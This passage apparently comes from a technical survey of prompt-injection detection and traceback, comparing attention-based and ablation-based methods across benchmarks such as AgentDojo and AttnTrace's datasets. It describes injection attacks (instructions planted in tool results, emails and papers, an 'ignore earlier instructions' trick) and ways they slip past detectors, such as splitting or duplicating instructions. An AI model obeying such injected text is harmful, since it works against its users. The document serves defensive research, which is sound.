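$$w_{l,h} = \frac{\mu_{\text{malicious}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{malicious}} + \sigma^2_{\text{benign}}}$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the head's focus score in each class. A head's weight is negative if attacks lower its focus score and positive if they raise it.

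They tested both detectors with five open models on four datasets. The deepset dataset consists of short single prompts. AgentDojo places injections in the results of tool calls that an AI agent makes during tasks such as banking. InjecAgent also tests agents that use tools, and LLMail-Inject contains attacks on an email assistant. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the models. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random benign input, so 0.5 is chance.

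| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training data | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, synthetic training data | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Heads chosen on synthetic data work well on short prompts but do barely better than chance on AgentDojo. Attention still contains a signal there, since AttnDA reaches 0.94 when it trains on other examples from AgentDojo. Attention Tracker improves only to 0.62 with the same training data, so its rule for choosing and combining heads must be part of the problem.

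A possible reason is that the AttnDA weights learned from AgentDojo differ from those learned from other datasets. Kawasaki and Lee compared the weights, for Qwen2-1.5B only, by cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. The AgentDojo weights had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from the other datasets. Two sets of weights from random resamples of AgentDojo had a similarity of 0.80, so sampling noise probably doesn't account for the difference.

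The direction of the effect also changed on AgentDojo, where 42 per cent of heads had a positive weight, meaning that attacks increased their focus on the user's instruction. These heads accounted for 27 per cent of the total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6 per cent on the other datasets. Attention Tracker discards all such heads, and in a plain average they would cancel out the heads whose focus decreases.

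The AgentDojo results come from only 51 examples, so the figures are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for AttnDA's score of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, which reflects only the choice of test examples. About a quarter of the AgentDojo heads did not have a stable sign across resamples. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that one set of heads works everywhere, but not to identify which heads an agent's defender should use.

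More elaborate weighting made transfer between benchmarks worse. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier for Qwen2-1.5B on AgentDojo. When it modeled correlations between heads in the same layer, it scored 0.98 on AgentDojo but 0.26 on InjecAgent, well below chance. The simpler version, which treats heads separately, scored 0.88 on AgentDojo and 0.84 on InjecAgent.

These results are about detecting whether an attack is present anywhere in the prompt. Traceback compares texts within one context and uses attention from the output, so the results apply to it only by analogy. Still, they help explain how AT2 could do worse on some attacks than an equal average, which underuses the best heads but avoids the risk of favoring the wrong ones.

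### Influence through earlier output

The last average is over the output tokens. In the answer "The civil war ended in 1917", only the final word or so contains the attacker's claim, yet the attention from "The" and "in" counts just as much. A context token can also influence a later part of the output indirectly, by influencing an earlier part, and the later part may give that token very little attention.

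An AI agent could easily produce this pattern. It might read a malicious web page, write in its reasoning that it should send a file to a certain address, and then issue a command to send it. While generating the command, it could take the address from its own reasoning and hardly attend to the web page.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces such indirect routes with a method called CAGE. CAGE can use any existing attribution method to score how much each part of the output depends on the prompt and on every earlier part of the output. It sets negative scores to zero, then divides the remaining scores for each part of the output by their sum so that they add up to 1. The results form a graph in which every link runs from an earlier part of the sequence to a later one.

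To find the total influence of a prompt text, CAGE multiplies the links along each path from that text to the output and adds up the paths. Suppose the prompt contains texts A and B, and the model writes two sentences with these links:

| | Text A | Text B | Sentence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Sentence 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

B's direct link to sentence 2 is twice as strong as A's, but sentence 2 depends mainly on sentence 1, which came almost entirely from A. With this indirect path included, A's influence is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and B's is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

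For longer outputs, let M be the matrix of all the direct links. M² contains the paths with two links, M³ those with three, and so on. Because every link runs forward, the paths have a limited length and the sum has a simple form, where I is the identity matrix:

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = M(I - M)^{-1}$$

This correction matters most when an investigator traces only the end of a long output. If the investigator in the example had averaged the direct links over both sentences, A would have scored 0.5 and B 0.15, which is the right order. Walker and Ewetz note that their sentence-level method gives the same result as direct attribution when the output is a single sentence. The method would therefore correct little in the AttnTrace experiments, where the answers are short and factual.

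Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. One test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the relevant ones. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average. They also deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in their main results, which included tests on long-context questions and on listing facts from a prompt.

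The gains were much smaller for the method closest to averaged attention, which multiplies attention weights by a gradient-based score. Its coverage rose from 0.52 to 0.62 with the smallest model, but by no more than 0.03 with two others, and it fell slightly with the fourth. When the underlying method instead removed one sentence at a time and measured the effect, coverage rose from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44. Tracing indirect influence is clearly worthwhile in general, but there is less reason to think it would fix the problems with attention scores. Walker and Ewetz did not test plain averaged attention or contexts with malicious texts.

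### Scoring windows in a single pass

Top-K averaging still depends on how someone cut the context into texts. *AgentWatcher*, which comes from some of the researchers behind AttnTrace, removes that step. Its system first averages the attention to each context token over all heads and all tokens of an agent's action. It then slides a window of 10 tokens along the whole context and averages the values inside it:

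$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=0}^{9} a(i+k)$$

The system takes the window with the highest score and adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap, totaling about 630 tokens. A second language model, the monitor, reads these passages and judges whether they contain an injected instruction. The attention weights come from one pass over the full context, with no subsampling.

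In a short window, neighbouring tokens dilute a sink token's score less. In the earlier example, a window with just one of the malicious text's five strong tokens would score about 0.0011, compared with 0.0006 for any window in the clean text. The surrounding 200 tokens matter because the sink may be only a full stop, and the monitor needs the instruction it belongs to.

The paper also tested other ways of choosing what the monitor reads, including average attention and AT2. It measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that still succeed with the defence in place. The table shows simple averages of the reported rates over six long-context datasets. The direct attack is a bare instruction, and the combined attack adds tricks such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

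| What the monitor reads | Direct attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| The whole context | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Texts chosen by average attention | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Texts chosen by AT2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Windows chosen by AgentWatcher | 0.03 | 0.003 |

Sliding windows do best, but a monitor that reads the whole context (second row) does just as well against combined attacks and only slightly worse against direct ones. Most of the protection therefore comes from the monitor, and the choice of passages makes a small difference. On AgentDojo the choice makes almost no difference, because every version of the defence cuts the attack success rate to 0.01 or less.

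Average attention does worse than no selection, which suggests that it sometimes leaves out all or part of the injected instruction. *AgentWatcher* attributes this to the fixed cuts between texts, which can split an instruction in two. Wang and colleagues' results for AttnTrace partly support this explanation. With three injections per document, its recall was 0.93 when the context was cut into 100-word pieces and 1.0 when it was cut into paragraphs, which are less likely to split an instruction. The advantage of sliding windows may therefore come more from where the cuts fall than from averaging over fewer tokens, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

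The results on the six long-context datasets also can't show how rival texts affect average attention. The prompt that generated the attacks asked for one malicious instruction per context, so competition from other injections can't explain average attention's weaker results there. Even with several injections, the success rate would be a poor measure of traceback, because the monitor can stop an attack when its input includes just one malicious instruction, while an investigator wants to find all of them. If five injections were far apart, three windows could cover at most three.

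## The case for measuring effects instead of attention

Competition, length and averaging could each keep attention from identifying a text that caused the output. All three explanations rely on the assumption that attention would otherwise identify the cause. Some researchers doubt this, because an attention weight shows how much of a token's value vector a head uses, but not how much that changes the output. If they are right, the spread of attention is a secondary problem, since even attention concentrated on a single text could be on the wrong one. Researchers can instead measure a text's effect directly by removing it and checking how the output changes.

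Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to a full stop and 0.10 to a name, but the full stop's value vector has a length of 0.1 and the name's has a length of 3. Multiplying weight by length gives 0.06 for the full stop and 0.30 for the name, so the name contributes five times as much to the head's output with a sixth of the attention. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions a published correction that takes these lengths into account. The correction doesn't cover later layers, which can amplify the head's output or leave it unused.

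### The dispute of 2019

The argument began with models older than today's language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of those vectors, which the model uses to predict, for example, whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

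To check the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. A τ of 0.30 means two rankings agree on the order of about 65 per cent of word pairs, where chance would give 50. On one set of newsgroup posts, the average τ between attention and deletion was 0.05 to 0.14.

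Agreement was much better in a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, where τ with gradients was about 0.65 on film reviews. Part of the mismatch therefore seems to arise before attention, because a BiLSTM's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours. Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so they should have the same problem. It may matter less for passages than for single words if most of the mixing happens within a passage.

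To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random and also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights favoured the word "waste". The predicted score stayed at 0.01 when altered weights favoured "was" instead. Shuffling the weights in that review changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

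Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a lower standard by asking only whether attention weights reflect the importance of items to the attention layer itself, regardless of earlier layers. In models that sort texts into five or ten classes, they set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the classification layer. This usually had more effect than doing the same to a random item's weight. But in at least 84 per cent of cases on each of four datasets, neither change altered the predicted class, even though these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer.

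Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the model's predicted class changed. In 10 of 16 models, ordering the removals by gradient instead of attention changed the class after fewer removals in more than half of the test cases. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

They suggest that many predictions stayed the same partly because several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. The same can happen in a context with several planted texts. If any one of three sentences would be enough, removing the most attended one changes nothing, even if the model relied on it. The unchanged predictions are therefore weaker evidence about attention than they first seem.

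Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the test with altered weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them by hand breaks the link that was supposed to make them informative. Altered weights are also easy to find, because a film review has 179 tokens on average and the prediction is a single number, and finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

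They ran four tests of their own on BiLSTMs:

- They fixed all the attention weights to be equal. On news articles this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960. That task hardly needs attention, so changing the weights there proves little. On medical records of possible diabetes patients, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight models from different random starting points. For some diabetes records, the weights varied a lot between these ordinary models, which makes the altered weights look less remarkable.
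- They used the BiLSTM's weights in a simpler network that processes every word on its own. On the diabetes records this network scored 0.753, compared with 0.404 with equal weights and 0.699 when it learned its own.
- They trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked with almost no loss of accuracy, though the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found. Such weights were usually poor guides for the simpler network, which scored 0.503 with them on the diabetes records.

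Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the explanation needs to be plausible, meaning convincing to people, or faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its output. An investigator needs a faithful one. Their own results give reason for caution about faithfulness, because models with different attention made nearly the same predictions. Their reply therefore helps traceback less than its title suggests. However, traceback doesn't need attention to give a unique explanation. If five planted passages would each produce the answer, different attention patterns could each point to a passage that caused it.

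These results are weak evidence about large language models, which have hundreds of attention heads in many layers, while the models tested had one attention layer near the output. *Order in the Court* also reports that explanation methods often disagree with one another, so a low correlation between attention and another method doesn't by itself show that attention is wrong. Still, in Jain and Wallace's tests, gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

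*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a more recent example, studies how language models sometimes break instructions not to produce a certain word. In the hardest cases, the mention of the forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention when the model broke the instruction and 0.012 when it complied. The words "do not" received 0.006 either way. Attention was nearly the same for opposite outcomes. But these figures are averages over heads and layers, which could hide a difference in a few decisive heads.

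### Scoring a text by its effect

Ablation methods start from a quantity v(S), the probability of the original output when the context contains only the texts in S. The software feeds the finished output to the model and reads off its probability, so the model doesn't need to generate new text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define this probability as the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so an output of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each would have a probability of about 0.12.

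Leave-one-out removes a single text t from the full context C and measures the drop:

$$\text{LOO}(t) = v(C) - v(C \setminus \{t\})$$

Single-text contribution does the opposite and uses t as the whole context:

$$\text{STC}(t) = v(\{t\})$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the texts to an empty context one at a time, in a random order, and noting how much the probability rises when t arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. For a context of n texts it equals

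$$\phi(t) = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the texts in S come before t. With 50 texts the sum has 2⁴⁹ terms, or about 560 trillion, so in practice software averages over a sample of random orders.

ContextCite removes random sets of texts and records the probability each time. It then fits a linear model to the results:

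$$\hat{v} = b + \sum_t w_t\, e_t$$

Here e is 1 if the text is present and 0 if absent, b is a constant, and the weight w is the text's score. The fitting procedure, Lasso, penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. The resulting sparse model suits a context in which only a few texts matter.

These methods have a weakness too, because shortening the context can change the probability of an output regardless of what the removed text said. Wang and colleagues give this noise as one reason for preferring attention in AttnTrace.

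### The same text several times

An invented example shows how redundancy affects these scores. A context contains m identical malicious texts and some clean ones. The output has probability 1 if at least one malicious text is present and 0 otherwise.

With m copies, where m is at least two, leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0, because the others still produce the output. Single-text contribution gives each copy a score of 1. For the Shapley value, only the first copy added changes the probability, and each copy is equally likely to be first, so each scores 1/m.

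The linear model's result depends on how many texts remain after each removal. If every text has an even chance of staying, the best weight for a copy is the average probability of the output when that copy is present, minus the average when it is absent. The first average is 1. The second is 1 − 1/2^(m−1), because the output disappears only if the other m − 1 copies are missing too. The weight is therefore 1/2^(m−1), and the Lasso penalty lowers it further.

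| Score of each copy | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-text contribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Linear model, before the penalty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

The clean texts score zero throughout, so with exact calculations every method except leave-one-out would rank all the copies first. Random sampling makes this less certain. With five copies, only one random removal in 32 takes out all of them, so only about four in 128 removals would show any effect. If there are 45 clean texts, about three of them would be missing from all four of those contexts by chance and would look as influential as the malicious ones. The Shapley value has a milder version of this problem. After ten random orders, a given copy has an 11 per cent chance of never having been first, which would leave it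 with a score of zero.

Attention behaves much like the Shapley value here. If m malicious texts receive nearly all of a head's attention and their positions don't matter, each gets about 1/m of it. Scores fall with any method that divides a fixed amount of credit among interchangeable texts, because each text's share must shrink as their number grows.

Single-text contribution avoids dividing credit among texts because it tests whether each text alone would be sufficient to produce the output, rather than whether the text was necessary, as leave-one-out does. This test suits an investigator who wants to find every planted text. But it gives full credit to a text that could have produced the output but didn't contribute to it, and it fails when the output depends on a combination of texts.

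### TracLLM's search

TracLLM, by Wang and colleagues, makes these scores practical to compute in long contexts by scoring groups of texts first. To find five texts among 200, it divides the context into about ten groups, scores each group with an existing ablation method, and keeps the five highest-scoring groups. It then splits those groups in half, scores the halves, keeps the top five again, and repeats until each group is a single text. The search scores at most about 60 groups instead of 200 texts.

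Redundant texts could make this search fail if it relied on leave-one-out. If five copies of a text were in five different groups, removing any one group would leave the output unchanged, and the search could discard all five copies in the first round. TracLLM reduces this risk by combining several methods and using the highest score any of them gives.

It also calculates Shapley values by averaging only the largest rises in probability that a text causes, for example the top 20 per cent, instead of all of them. Wang and colleagues introduced this mainly for texts whose effect depends on other texts, but it should help with copies too. In the invented example with five copies, each is first in about a fifth of the orders, so the average of its top fifth is about 1 instead of 0.2. With ten copies, that average would be about 0.5. Like single-text contribution, this comes closer to measuring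 what a text can do under the most favourable conditions.

### Repeated facts in ordinary documents

Redundancy also occurs without an attacker. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied long documents with charts and tables, such as financial reports, which often repeat a figure in the text or in a summary. In a test sample from one benchmark, 19.5 per cent of questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location the benchmark marked as its source.

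They then covered parts of the documents and asked the questions again. For facts with copies, they first covered only the marked source, then every known instance. The table includes questions that the model had answered correctly with nothing covered.

| Model | Questions | Still correct, source covered | Still correct, every instance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
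| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41 to 56 per cent of the answers survived the first mask but failed under the second. For these questions, a test that covers only one region would correctly show that the region is unnecessary, but that wouldn't mean the answer didn't depend on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers, so losing content in general doesn't explain the result.

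Yuan and colleagues used few questions and selected them so that a copy was always present. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 also failed a validity check because they answered too many control questions correctly after the only known instance was gone. In most of those cases, the fact was still visible somewhere. Missed instances would make the effect of copies look smaller, so they probably don't explain the result.

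The same paper ran ContextCite on the text-only model. When a fact had copies, the marked source scored about a third as much as a source without copies, and its average rank also fell, from 2.7 to 13.0. All the instances of the fact together scored about as much as a single source would have. This roughly matches the calculation for the linear model, which gives each text half the credit if there are two and a quarter if there are three.

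Covering all the copies at once would solve the problem if an investigator knew where they were. Yuan and colleagues built a detector that looks for them automatically, and covering what it found had 78 per cent of the effect of covering every annotated instance. But the detector starts from a known source and looks for the same fact elsewhere, so in an attack an investigator would first need to find one malicious text, and the others might be worded differently. Even covering the whole set shows only that the answer depended on at least one copy, not which one the model used.

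### When the model already knows the answer

Knowledge from training acts like an extra copy of a supporting text that can't be removed. Suppose a model would give an answer with probability 0.8 from memory, and a supporting text raises this to 0.9. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the linear model would all give the text a score of 0.1. Single-text contribution handles copies in the context best, but it handles knowledge from training badly. It would give the supporting text 0.9 and every irrelevant text 0.8, because the model can already answer from memory.

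*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests the problem by fine-tuning three open models on cybersecurity documents to add knowledge, then comparing each with its original version. Each context held three segments from those documents and three from documents not used in the fine-tuning. The researchers tested ContextCite, TracLLM, AttriBoT and TokenShapley. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation, and TokenShapley calculates Shapley-style scores from the model's internal vectors.

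After fine-tuning, scores shifted down for the three methods that rely on the probability of the output and changed only slightly for TokenShapley. Rankings changed for all four methods. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most, agreement between the two versions of a model was 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six segments would agree at about 0.33 on average, so some of these rankings were hardly more alike than chance. New knowledge may not be the only reason, since methods that use random removals can produce unstable rankings even when the model hasn't changed.

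The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which segments the model had already learned. They assumed that a relevant segment with little effect must repeat something in the model's memory. The best method was right for 52 per cent of segments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A low score alone doesn't show whether a text is irrelevant or the model already knew what it contains.

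An attacker's false answer is rarely in the model's memory, but some attacks aim for an output that the model might have produced anyway. Wang and colleagues cite a Nikkei investigation that found hidden instructions in research papers from 14 universities, telling language models to write only positive reviews. If a model tends to review papers favourably, removing the instruction might barely change the probability of the review, so an ablation method could miss the injection. Attention could still identify the instruction, but it wouldn't show that the instruction had affected the review.

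### Attention from a different model

The best practical argument for attention is that it can help find the texts behind an output even when another model produced that output. Wang and colleagues used attention from Llama-3.1-8B to trace both that model's outputs and GPT-5's. In prompt-injection tests, their method, AttnTrace, found nearly as large a share of the malicious texts behind GPT-5's outputs as behind Llama's. Llama's attention clearly can't record what caused GPT-5's outputs, but it is still useful for finding texts to investigate.

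Llama's attention had no part in producing GPT-5's answer. But if the two models respond to injected instructions in similar ways, the texts that Llama attends to will often be the ones that influenced GPT-5. An ablation method run on Llama would have the same limitation, because it would measure effects on Llama's probabilities.

A simpler explanation for this success is that the malicious texts resemble the output. Each injected instruction in these tests contains the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the attack counts as successful only if the output contains that answer. A plain text search for the answer would probably find most of the malicious texts too, so the result doesn't show whether the method traces influence or only finds similar text.

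A harder test would include a text that repeats the false answer but has no effect on GPT-5, perhaps because the text describes the answer as a known error. Llama might attend to this text as much as to the real injection. The two models could also follow different injections, in which case Llama's attention would point to a text that didn't affect GPT-5's output.

An investigator can check the suspected texts by removing all of them and asking GPT-5 the question again. This requires only access to the model, not its attention weights or probabilities. Removing the texts one at a time wouldn't work, because any that remained could lead to the same answer. If the false answer disappears, at least one of the removed texts probably contributed to it. If it persists, the traceback may have missed a malicious text, or GPT-5 might have given that answer without any of them.

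## Does thinner attention change which texts rank highest?

When several planted texts push a model towards the same answer, each tends to get less attention. Wang and colleagues showed this on HotpotQA by replacing clean passages with malicious ones while keeping the context length fixed. As the number of malicious passages rose, the highest attention weight on any of their tokens fell. They think this dispersion is one reason averaged attention misses malicious texts.

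An investigator ranks the texts, so thinner attention matters only if it moves a clean text above a malicious one, which it can't do within a single softmax.

### Why one softmax keeps its order

Take a token a in a malicious text and a token b in a clean one, with logits β_a and β_b. Let Z be the denominator of the softmax, which is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Then

$$\frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_b} = \frac{e^{\beta_a}/Z}{e^{\beta_b}/Z} = e^{\beta_a - \beta_b}$$

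The ratio of two tokens' attention weights depends only on their own logits, because the softmax denominator Z cancels. Adding texts increases Z and shrinks every existing token's weight by the same factor. A text's average weight shrinks by that factor too, whether taken over all its tokens or only its top K, so the existing texts stay in the same order.

*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) makes the same point about a "null" option in the softmax. Like the sink that Gollapudi and colleagues added, this option lowers the total attention to real tokens but preserves their shares relative to one another. Adding a rival text has the same effect on the tokens already in the context.

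The proof covers one head in one layer, for one output token, with fixed logits. Averaged attention combines many such softmaxes. A 20-token answer from Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads, involves 13,440 of them, and rivals can shrink the weights by a different factor in each.

### How a clean text can overtake

An invented example with two heads shows how this could change the ranking. The context has 1,000 tokens. In the first head, each malicious text has one key token whose logit is 6 above every ordinary token's, so its exponential is about 403 times as large. With one malicious text, its key token gets 403/(403 + 999), or about 0.29 of the attention. With five malicious texts in place of clean ones, each key token gets 403/(5 × 403 + 995), or about 0.13.

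The second head doesn't respond to the malicious texts and always gives 0.15 of its attention to a sink token in one of the clean texts. All the texts have the same length, and their other tokens get almost no attention, so we only need to compare the key token with the sink token.

| Malicious texts | Key token, head 1 | Sink token, head 2 | Key token, average | Sink token, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
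| 1 | 0.288 | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.150 | 0.112 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.183 | 0.150 | 0.091 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.155 | 0.150 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.150 | 0.067 | 0.075 |

The malicious text ranks first when there is only one, but the clean text ranks first when there are five malicious texts. The order within each head doesn't change, since the first head always ranks the malicious texts above the clean one and the second always ranks them below it. With five malicious texts, a list of the top five texts would contain the clean text and four of the malicious ones, so precision and recall would both be 0.8.

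The clean text overtakes because rivals take most attention from the heads that respond to the attack. Suppose a malicious text's key token has weight p in some head when it is the only malicious text. If r − 1 equally strong rivals join it, the weight becomes

$$\frac{p}{1 + (r-1)\,p}$$

For r = 5, a weight of 0.9 falls to about 0.20, while a weight of 0.01 falls only to 0.0096. The clean text loses little attention in the first head because it had almost none there. Its score comes from the second head, where the rivals have no effect.

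Adding ordinary text would not reverse the order here. If the context grew to 10,000 tokens with one malicious text and the same logits, the key token's weight would fall to 0.039 and the sink token's to 0.017. The malicious text would still rank first, by a slightly larger ratio than before. (This assumes that the sink loses attention as the context grows. If it kept its 0.15 at any length, the clean text would overtake.)

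Real models could have many heads like the second one. Some respond mainly to punctuation, and others may respond to words in the question. *ReAttn* (2026), which studies ranking search results by attention, finds that irrelevant documents can get inflated scores when they share words with the query, unless the method gives less weight to words that many documents contain. This probably matters in the knowledge-corruption tests, because a retrieval system chose the clean passages for their similarity to the question.

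Averaging over output tokens can have the same effect, because competing texts may lower the malicious texts' scores mostly at the one or two output tokens that state the false answer.

### Other ways the order can change

The ratio argument also fails if adding a text changes the logits. Tokens attend to earlier ones in the context, so an added text can alter the query and the keys of all the texts after it. Suppose a malicious token's logit starts 1 point above a clean token's, which gives it 2.7 times as much attention. If its logit then falls by 1.5 points, the clean token gets 1.6 times as much attention as the malicious one, which reverses their order within that head. In Gollapudi and colleagues' retrieval model, the correct document's highest logit fell by more than 11 points as the collection grew, so changes of this size are possible.

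It is less clear that rival texts would cause such a change. In the two-head example, the five malicious texts together get 0.67 of the first head's attention, compared with 0.29 for one alone. If their value vectors are similar, as they might be for copies of one instruction, later layers receive more of the attacker's message than they would from one text, even though each text contributes less. Rivals with different wording could have a different effect.

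*Attention Basin* (2025) reports that a document's share of attention also depends on its position in the context. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), which uses attention to filter out poisoned passages, notes that tokens near the point of generation get slightly more attention, and reorders the passages to reduce this effect. In its tests, though, a poisoned passage stood out at any position. A small advantage from position would therefore matter most when several malicious texts split the attention and each has only a small lead over the clean texts. With four malicious texts in the two-head example, the averages are 0.077 for a malicious text and 0.075 for a clean one, so a clean text near the end of the prompt could easily make up the difference.

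If a method compares scores with a fixed threshold, thinner attention can cause misses even when the order stays the same. The filter in *Through the Stealth Lens* removes the highest-scoring passage until the variance of the scores drops below a chosen threshold or it has removed a set share of the passages. Suppose ten passages have scores that sum to 1. If one poisoned passage has the whole score, the variance is 0.09. If five poisoned passages share it equally, the variance is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.02, the filter would remove the single poisoned passage but none of the five.

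Wang and colleagues had a related problem with Attention Tracker, the injection detector, because its best threshold changed with context length. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces claims in a conversation back to earlier turns and avoids fixed thresholds for this reason. Its attention scores typically lie between 0.01 and 0.15 and aren't comparable across parts of a conversation, so it keeps any turn that scores at least 85 per cent of the highest score at that step.

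Thresholds can't explain the misses in the AttnTrace experiments, where every method reports its five highest-scoring texts.

### The AttnTrace benchmark

Wang and colleagues compare ten traceback methods on six datasets. They use MuSiQue, NarrativeQA and QMSum (meeting transcripts with questions about them) to test prompt injection in long documents, and NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO to test knowledge corruption. The main comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. They also test AttnTrace, but not the other methods, on the outputs of other models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5.

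Each long document contains the same instruction inserted five times, and each set of 50 retrieved passages contains up to five planted ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong answers that the inserted instructions ask for. AttnTrace averages the attention weights of the top five tokens in each text and scores the texts in 30 random subsets, each with 40 per cent of the context.

The table gives each method's precision with N = 5. The last two columns give the time per answer on 80 GB A100 GPUs, as a range over the three datasets of each kind. All rows except the last are for Llama-3.1-8B.

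| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds, injection | Seconds, corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.9–3.3 | 0.7–0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 2.5–4.0 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Single-text contribution | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 4.0–5.4 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 182–464 | 19–33 |
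| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 359–645 | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 19–44 | 6–9 |
| Averaged attention, Qwen-2-7B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.6–3.2 | 0.5–0.7 |

On the knowledge-corruption datasets, recall is within 0.01 of precision. On the other datasets, recall is lower, at 0.63 to 0.64 for averaged attention with Llama.

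The remaining methods do worse than AttnTrace. With Llama, sampled Shapley values have a precision of 0.68 to 0.82 and ContextCite 0.72 to 0.90. Asking the model to cite its own sources gives 0.61 to 0.74 on knowledge corruption but only 0.21 to 0.25 on prompt injection, where an attacker's instruction may also interfere with its citations. A gradient method never exceeds 0.33.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare their method, AttnTrace, with RAGOrigin, a traceback method for retrieval systems that measures each text's contribution separately. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) introduced RAGOrigin. It takes less time than AttnTrace and has a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on all six datasets, matching or beating AttnTrace on each. But when an attacker splits one instruction over several texts, so that no text is enough by itself, RAGOrigin's precision drops to about 0.33, compared with 0.78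 to 0.84 for AttnTrace.

### Reading the results

On NQ, averaged attention does as well as single-text contribution and nearly as well as TracLLM, which takes about 180 times as long. On MS-MARCO, it beats both. Picking five of the 50 passages at random would give a precision of about 0.10. With at most 100 questions per dataset, gaps of a few hundredths could be noise, but the gap of 0.20 between averaged attention and AttnTrace on HotpotQA is too large to be chance.

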